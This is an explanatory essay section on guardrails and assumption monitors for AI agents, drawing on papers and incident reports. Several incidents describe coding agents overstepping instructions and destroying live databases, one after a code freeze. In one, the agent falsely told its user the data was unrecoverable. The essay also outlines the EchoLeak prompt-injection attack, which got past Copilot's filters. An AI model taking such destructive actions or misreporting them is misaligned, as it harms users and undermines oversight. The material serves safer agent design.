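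Finding proofs seems to be a smaller problem than deciding what to prove and what to assume. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how the head of Claude Code used Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise part of Anthropic's software, mostly in Lean, and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They argue that as proofs get easier to produce, these decisions become the bottleneck. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of expertise, but the travel contract supports their point. Its proofs need only simple arithmetic and checks against short lists, yet its goal is wrong for most families.

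An agent may still fail to find a proof in time, since no method finds a proof for every true statement. Allowing more time also makes the statement harder to prove. In another of the paper's examples, an agent runs cloud computing jobs within a budget, and the bill grows while it searches for a proof. If the jobs cost €1 per control step, a proof that allows for 30 steps must leave €30 to spare. An agent that finds no proof in time doesn't break any clause, but it may lose the room it wanted to book.

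Nobody has measured how often this would happen. The paper formalizes its definitions and proves its theorems in Lean, but the travel session is only an illustration, and it reports no trial with a working agent. Ciliberto and colleagues say an evaluation should test whether contracts capture the intended task, whether agents find proofs in time, and whether they finish useful work at an acceptable cost. It should also count rejected calls.

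### Checking events without a proof from the agent

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) describes contracts for agents that look for security holes in a client's systems. These agents must be free to attack those systems but no others. The contracts don't require the agent to supply proofs. In the paper's example, the agent may test only subdomains of example.com. It may send at most 10,000 requests, all of them GET or HEAD, which are meant to read information without changing it. It may send its findings only to the operator's dashboard.

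Before each event, such as a web request, a monitor checks five things:

- The target is in scope.
- The contract allows this kind of event.
- The contract doesn't explicitly forbid it.
- The event fits within the remaining budget.
- Any declared disclosure goes to an approved recipient.

Ordinary code can always decide these. Suppose a page on the client's site redirects the agent to admin.example-corp.com. The monitor allows the request for the original page, because its target is in scope, but blocks the request that would follow the redirect.

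David and colleagues prove once, in Lean, that the events the monitor allows satisfy the contract, whatever the agent tries. The proof is a short induction. An empty record of events satisfies the contract, and the monitor adds an event only if the record would still satisfy it afterwards.

The theorem depends on complete mediation, which the paper calls the Effect Observability Assumption, and on a correct description of every event. Lean can't check either, so the paper lists both as obligations for whoever installs the monitor. The description is easy to get wrong. For example, a monitor in the operating system can detect where an encrypted request is going but not whether it is a GET or a POST, so the monitor has to inspect the request before encryption.

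The guarantee also covers only what the events record. In the example, an event includes a request's destination, method and size, but not the page requested or the content sent. A GET request for a list of users therefore looks the same as one for a badly designed page that deletes a user. The monitor would allow both, and the contract would count as satisfied.

Ciliberto and colleagues could express "the agent deletes no users" as a clause, but someone would first have to model what each page on the client's site does. That is feasible for a payment provider with documented limits. Nobody has such a model for a website with unknown security holes, and the agent's job is to find out what its pages really do. David and colleagues' simpler contract suits that work better, though they haven't tested it with a working agent either.

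## What happens when an assumption fails in deployment?

If a GET request did delete a user, David and colleagues' monitor would let it through, and the client would find out only when somebody couldn't log in. That is one of four things that can happen when an assumption fails. For the refund agent, they are:

- **Silent approval:** the guardrail keeps allowing refunds on the strength of wrong records, and nobody notices.
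- **Full stop:** the guardrail blocks every refund, including those the shop owes.
- **Restricted mode:** the agent may still do things that are safe without the failed assumption.
- **Handover:** a person makes the decisions until somebody fixes the problem.

When an assumption fails, a guardrail can accidentally approve an action without warning or stop the agent completely, depending on whether the wrong information makes the action look allowed or forbidden. Switching to a restricted mode or handing over the task requires a way to detect the failure and an earlier decision about what the agent may still do or who takes over.

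The incidents below all began with silent approvals. In most of them, the software that should have limited the damage worked as designed.

### An old file on a new laptop

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev (2026) describes using Claude Code on 26 February 2026 to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent deleted a different system, the platform that runs his courses, along with two and a half years of students' work.

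Grigorev managed both systems with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources such as databases and networks. Terraform keeps a list of the resources it manages in a "state file", and its destroy command deletes whatever is on the list. The agent had advised him to keep the two projects separate, but combining them saved $5 to $10 a month. The evening went like this:

1. Grigorev had changed laptops and left the state file on the old one. Without the list, Terraform treated everything as missing and began creating it again.
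2. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the run and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new laptop so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent put the old file in place of the current one, and he didn't notice.
4. The agent switched to the destroy command, on the grounds that Terraform had created the duplicates. This seemed sensible to Grigorev, so he let it run. But the list now described the live platform, and Terraform deleted that.

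Fortune (2026) attributes the deletion to a setup mistake on the new laptop. The missing file explains the duplicates, but the deletion happened after Grigorev had supplied the file.

Terraform can show its plan and wait for a person to approve it, but this command ran with automatic approval. The state file was the remaining safeguard. It worked as designed, but a user's well-meant action had made it wrong to assume that the file listed only the duplicates.

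Grigorev had also assumed that his automatic backups would survive, but they disappeared along with the database. AWS staff found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He now keeps the state file in shared storage, has turned on deletion protection, and makes backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, a program restores the latest backup and runs a query on it to check that it works. He no longer lets the agent run Terraform commands.

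### A token for managing domains

Two months later, on 24 April, an agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, whose software car rental companies use for bookings and payments. Its founder describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane, 2026). The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. It used an access token from an unrelated file to send one command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service.

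The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unasked, but only as text in a prompt. The actual guardrail was Railway's check of the token, which worked as designed because the token was valid. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete databases.

He complains that Railway offers no way to limit a token. Abdelwahab, of Railway, replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026) that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Both are partly right. A token limited to the test environment would probably have prevented this deletion, but the tokens Abdelwahab describes can be limited only by workspace, project or environment, not to domains.

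The chance to undo the deletion depended on another assumption. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway's API documentation warned that the deletion was permanent, and when another customer lost a volume on 13 April, an employee explained the difference in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026). The assumption was written down, but not where Crane would have seen it when he created a token for domains.

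On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect their cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his clients reconstruct bookings from emails and payment records. Railway later recovered all the data. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), API deletions had the same 48-hour delay as website deletions by 1 May. Railway now also delays deleting backups.

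### A freeze that existed only in words

In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened during a "code and action freeze", when nobody is supposed to change the live system. The data belonged to SaaStr, a community for software companies. Its founder, Jason Lemkin, was trying out Replit.

The freeze was a set of instructions to the agent, eleven of them in capital letters. SaaStr found that Replit had no way to enforce it, so there was no safeguard. SaaStr had also assumed that the test version of its app used a separate database, but the test and live versions shared one. After some queries returned nothing, the agent ran commands that wiped the live data.

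The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. He tried Replit's rollback anyway, and it worked. If he had relied on the agent's description of the recovery tools, he might have given up on data that was still there.

Replit responded by giving each app two databases, one for development and one for live data. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, so an agent that ignores an instruction no longer has a direct route to live data by default. Replit also added a planning-only mode, but SaaStr points out that this doesn't enforce a code freeze.

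### Trusted routes

An attacker can make an assumption false on purpose. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If Copilot later read that email while answering a question, its answer could include a web address with confidential data in it, and the employee's software would contact that address automatically.

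*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes three safeguards that the attack got past. A classifier for injected instructions missed the email, and a filter for outside links missed the web address. A list of approved websites worked as designed, but it included a Microsoft service that would forward the request to an outside server. The list relied on the assumption that approved sites don't pass data on to unapproved ones.

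Security researchers reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Microsoft told customers that nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

In July 2025, an attacker used a token with excessive permissions to add malicious code to an extension for Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q. The release process relied on the assumption that all code in the repository was authorized, so it automatically sent the malicious code to users. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that the code contained a syntax error and never ran. Amazon replaced the token and released a clean version.

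### Watching the assumption itself

A conduct monitor compares each of the agent's actions with a rule, while an assumption monitor checks whether the facts behind the rule still hold. Grigorev's agent had permission to delete what Terraform had just created, and the destroy command looked like a way to do that. An assumption monitor could have checked the creation dates of the resources in the state file and found that many were created long before that evening. His nightly restore is also an assumption monitor, because it tests the backups regardless of what any agent does.

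A monitor needs a description of normal situations to detect an abnormal one. DeVries, Fredericks and Cheng present a method for this, called Aether, in *Analysis and Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems via Environmental Domain Knowledge & Modeling*. Engineers write a model of the system and a model of the situations they expect it to meet. Before deployment, a solver searches for an expected situation in which the system would fail. During use, generated code checks whether the current situation is among the expected ones. This resembles checking whether a robot is still inside its operational design domain.

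Their example is a baby monitor with a scale and a motion sensor. The alarm sounds unless the scale shows at least 1 pound and the sensor has detected motion in the past 3 seconds. The expected situations are:

| Situation | Weight | Motion | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child in the crib, moving | 1 to 15 pounds | Yes | Off |
| Child in the crib, not moving | 1 to 15 pounds | No | On |
| Child not in the crib | Under 1 pound | No | On |

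Suppose a cat climbs in and lies on the child. The scale shows 18 pounds and the sensor detects the cat's movements, so the alarm stays off. A monitor that checks the system's own rules would detect no violation. Aether detects that 18 pounds fits none of the expected situations, so the device can sound the alarm as a precaution.

Aether can't distinguish situations that produce the same sensor readings. DeVries and colleagues mention a child who climbs out just as a cat climbs in, and a scale that gets stuck on one reading. The weight limit can also cause errors. A 7-pound newborn and a 7-pound cat together weigh 14 pounds, which Aether would accept as one moving child. A healthy older baby will pass 15 pounds and set off the alarm every night until somebody updates the model. The paper works through this one example and doesn't measure how often either kind of mistake would occur.

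### Combining several uncertain assumptions

Aether outputs a yes or no, whereas Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues estimate the probability that each assumption holds in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021). They first prove that a system is safe under explicit assumptions. Then they build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it on past data, so that when it outputs 0.8, the assumption holds about 80% of the time. Finally, they combine the estimates in a way that fits the proof.

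If the proof needs both of two assumptions, the simplest method is to multiply:

C = M₁ × M₂

Suppose the shop is 90% confident that its order record is current and 80% confident that the login identifies the customer. If the two are independent, its confidence that both are true should be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Averaging them would give 0.85, which is too high because the probability that both are true can't exceed the 0.8 probability that the login is right.

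Multiplying treats the assumptions as independent. Ruchkin and colleagues warn that this may understate the risk when failures share a cause. A second copy of the order database adds little protection if both copies get their data from the same feed, and the same is true of a second approver who misses the same commands as the first.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car that has to build up speed to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps, and a simulated underwater vehicle that has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline. For each, one monitor estimated whether the machine had started in, or was now in, a state that the proof covers. Another tested whether the machine was behaving as its model predicts. The score below is the chance that a monitor reports higher confidence for a case that turned out safe than for one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

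| Monitor | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| State covered by the proof | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Behaviour matches the model | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Weighted average of both | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Product of both | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Combining the monitors helped more for the car than for the vehicle. For the vehicle, a method that also learned from data how the two monitors behave together scored 0.92.

The predictions worked because safety depended on these assumptions. When the assumptions failed, only 18% of the car's runs and 6% of the vehicle's were safe. If the runs had often stayed safe anyway, a failed assumption would have been a poor warning.

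The product's estimates were still wrong by 11 to 13 percentage points on average, and the proved limits on its error apply to only two assumptions. When the researchers tried to make the monitors more cautious, one monitor for the car became more cautious overall but less so when its confidence was 90% or more, which is when a mistake would matter most. The researchers suggest using such monitors for early warnings, not for final decisions about safety.

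### Evidence that comes indirectly or too late

A program can measure the age of a database, but it has to infer what a user wants from what the user writes, approves and corrects. Grigorev wanted to keep his course platform and had told the agent to delete only the duplicates, but he let the destroy command run because he misunderstood what it would delete. A monitor that took his silence as consent would have been wrong, and what he wanted became obvious only when he found the platform down.

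In other cases, it becomes clear that an assumption has failed only after the failure causes harm. For example, someone who steals a customer's password can pass as that customer until the customer reports a problem.

Ruchkin and colleagues' monitors can become more reliable over time because they use a series of observations. To test whether the machine matches its model, they use the last six observations for the car and the last four for the underwater vehicle. This works when danger builds up gradually, but a deletion needs only one command. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, which is fast for a person, but the deletion took nine seconds. For actions like this, the assumption monitor has to run first. The shop should therefore check the age of its order record before each refund, rather than wait for double payments to appear in the monthly accounts.

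### When the order database goes stale

Suppose another company runs the shop's order system, and the guardrail reads a copy that updates every minute. The shop then can't use the database command that checks and updates the refund total in one step. At 14:00, the copy stops updating.

At 14:10, a clerk refunds an $80 order in full over the phone. At 14:20, the customer asks the agent for the same refund, perhaps because the money hasn't arrived yet. The guardrail checks a copy of the shop's records that doesn't include the first refund, so it lets the agent pay another $80. Every check passes, and the log shows no violation.

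The agent's own refunds don't reach the copy either, so if the customer asks again at 14:30 and 14:40, the guardrail will allow $80 each time.

To detect the failure, the shop needs something to measure. The time of the latest order won't do, since a quiet night would look like a fault. The order system could instead write the current time into the database every minute, and the guardrail could compare the latest of these "heartbeats" with its own clock:

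```
age = now - latest_heartbeat(copy)

if age <= 2 minutes:      use the normal refund check
else if age <= 1 hour:    use restricted mode
else:                     send every refund to a clerk
```

At 14:20, the latest heartbeat is 20 minutes old, so the agent is in restricted mode. Lowering the refund limit to $20 would reduce the loss but wouldn't restore the guarantee, because the agent could still refund another $20 on an order that the clerk has already refunded. Restricted mode can keep the guarantee only if it doesn't rely on the copy. If the payment provider can report how much it has refunded on the order, the guardrail can use that figure. Otherwise, the agent can accept requests and hold the payments until the copy is up to date.

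The shop may decide to pay small refunds anyway to avoid annoying customers. It should then keep its own list of refunds since 14:00 and limit their total to $20 per order. If nobody else overpays, no customer can receive more than $20 extra.

Sending refunds to a clerk helps only if the clerk can see the main order system, because a clerk who looks at the same copy as the agent will make the same mistake.

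The heartbeat also depends on assumptions. It shows that data is getting through but not that the data is correct, so it continues as normal if the clerk's refund never enters the order system. If the guardrail's clock runs an hour slow, a stale copy will look fresh. When updates resume, a new heartbeat proves that the copy is complete only if updates arrive in order. Once the copy is complete, the shop can check the requests it held. It should also recheck the refunds it paid between 14:00 and 14:02, before the monitor could react.

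### What each response costs

| Response | Main cost | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Legitimate work waits | Stopping is safe at that moment |
| Reduce permissions | Somebody has to design and test another mode | The remaining actions don't need the failed assumption |
| Ask a person | Attention and delay | The person knows something the guardrail doesn't |
| Undo | Storage, or a delay before an action becomes final | Somebody notices in time, and the means of recovery survive |

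Stopping can leave a job half done, even when it looks like the safe choice. Grigorev cancelled Terraform's first run after it had created some of the duplicates, and the attempt to clean those up led to the deletion. If a guardrail stops a refund after it is recorded but before it is paid, the record will show a refund that the customer hasn't received.

Most of the work of reducing an agent's permissions comes at the start. Replit had to move its customers' apps to separate databases, but an agent can then experiment freely on test data.

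Asking users for permission is easy to build, and software makers often rely on it. In June 2026, AWS disclosed in *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) that the software behind its Amazon Q plugins could automatically run commands hidden in a malicious project. The last protection was a prompt asking the user to trust the project, which someone who wanted to start work could accept with one click.

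Letting users undo an agent's actions doesn't interrupt them unless something goes wrong. According to Abdelwahab's account of Railway's software, when a user deletes a volume, Railway schedules the deletion for later, and the user can cancel it in the meantime. But somebody has to notice the mistake before the deletion takes effect. If an agent deletes a database on Friday evening and the staff return on Monday morning, a 48-hour delay would be too short. Replit's *Data recovery* lists seven days of history for live databases on one of its paid plans.

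Recovery can also leave records inconsistent. After Crane restored his three-month-old backup, his newer customers no longer had accounts in his database, but the payment service Stripe was still billing them. He expected the clean-up to take weeks.

The shop can't reverse a refund once the customer has the money. It could hold each refund for a day and cancel any that turn out to be wrong, but every honest customer would then wait an extra day.

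### The case against stopping by default

ContrAgent blocks as soon as an assumption fails, which seems prudent where money is involved. But people switch off a guardrail that blocks them too often, and then they lose its protection.

Even a good monitor can raise mostly false alarms, because assumptions seldom fail. Suppose an assumption fails in 1 session out of 1,000, and the monitor detects every failure but also raises an alarm in 2% of the other sessions. The shop will get about 20 false alarms for every real one. A manager with a queue of angry customers may well respond by raising the heartbeat limit from two minutes to a day.

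The evidence that users react this way comes from permission prompts, which most Claude Code users had bypassed or loosened by the summer of 2026. But prompts can appear dozens of times in a session, while a database may go stale only a few times a year. People may be more willing to accept a rare stop, especially if they can see the reason for it.

Some false alarms come from assumptions that are stricter than necessary. Ruchkin and colleagues describe a proof that holds only if the sensors make no errors. Real sensors always make some, so the monitor would raise alarms almost constantly. A weaker assumption avoids this. If the shop designed its refund check to tolerate a copy that is ten minutes old, short delays wouldn't set off the monitor.

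The objection is also much weaker if the guardrail stops only actions that depend on the failed assumption and can't be undone. While the order copy is out of date, the agent can still explain the returns policy and record a customer's complaint.

Limits that rarely interrupt users give them little reason to remove them. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Grigorev, argues that restricting what an agent can reach matters more than trying to block every dangerous command. Replit's separate databases restrict an agent's reach, and Railway's delay also protects users without getting in their way. Grigorev is stricter with himself and now runs every Terraform command by hand. That is practical for someone who changes his servers occasionally, but a shop that pays hundreds of refunds a day couldn't issue each one by hand.

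The shop will still have to stop all refunds sometimes, and a manager will sometimes have a good reason to overrule the stop. An override that covers one refund or expires after an hour lets the manager deal with the customer without leaving the guardrail off permanently.
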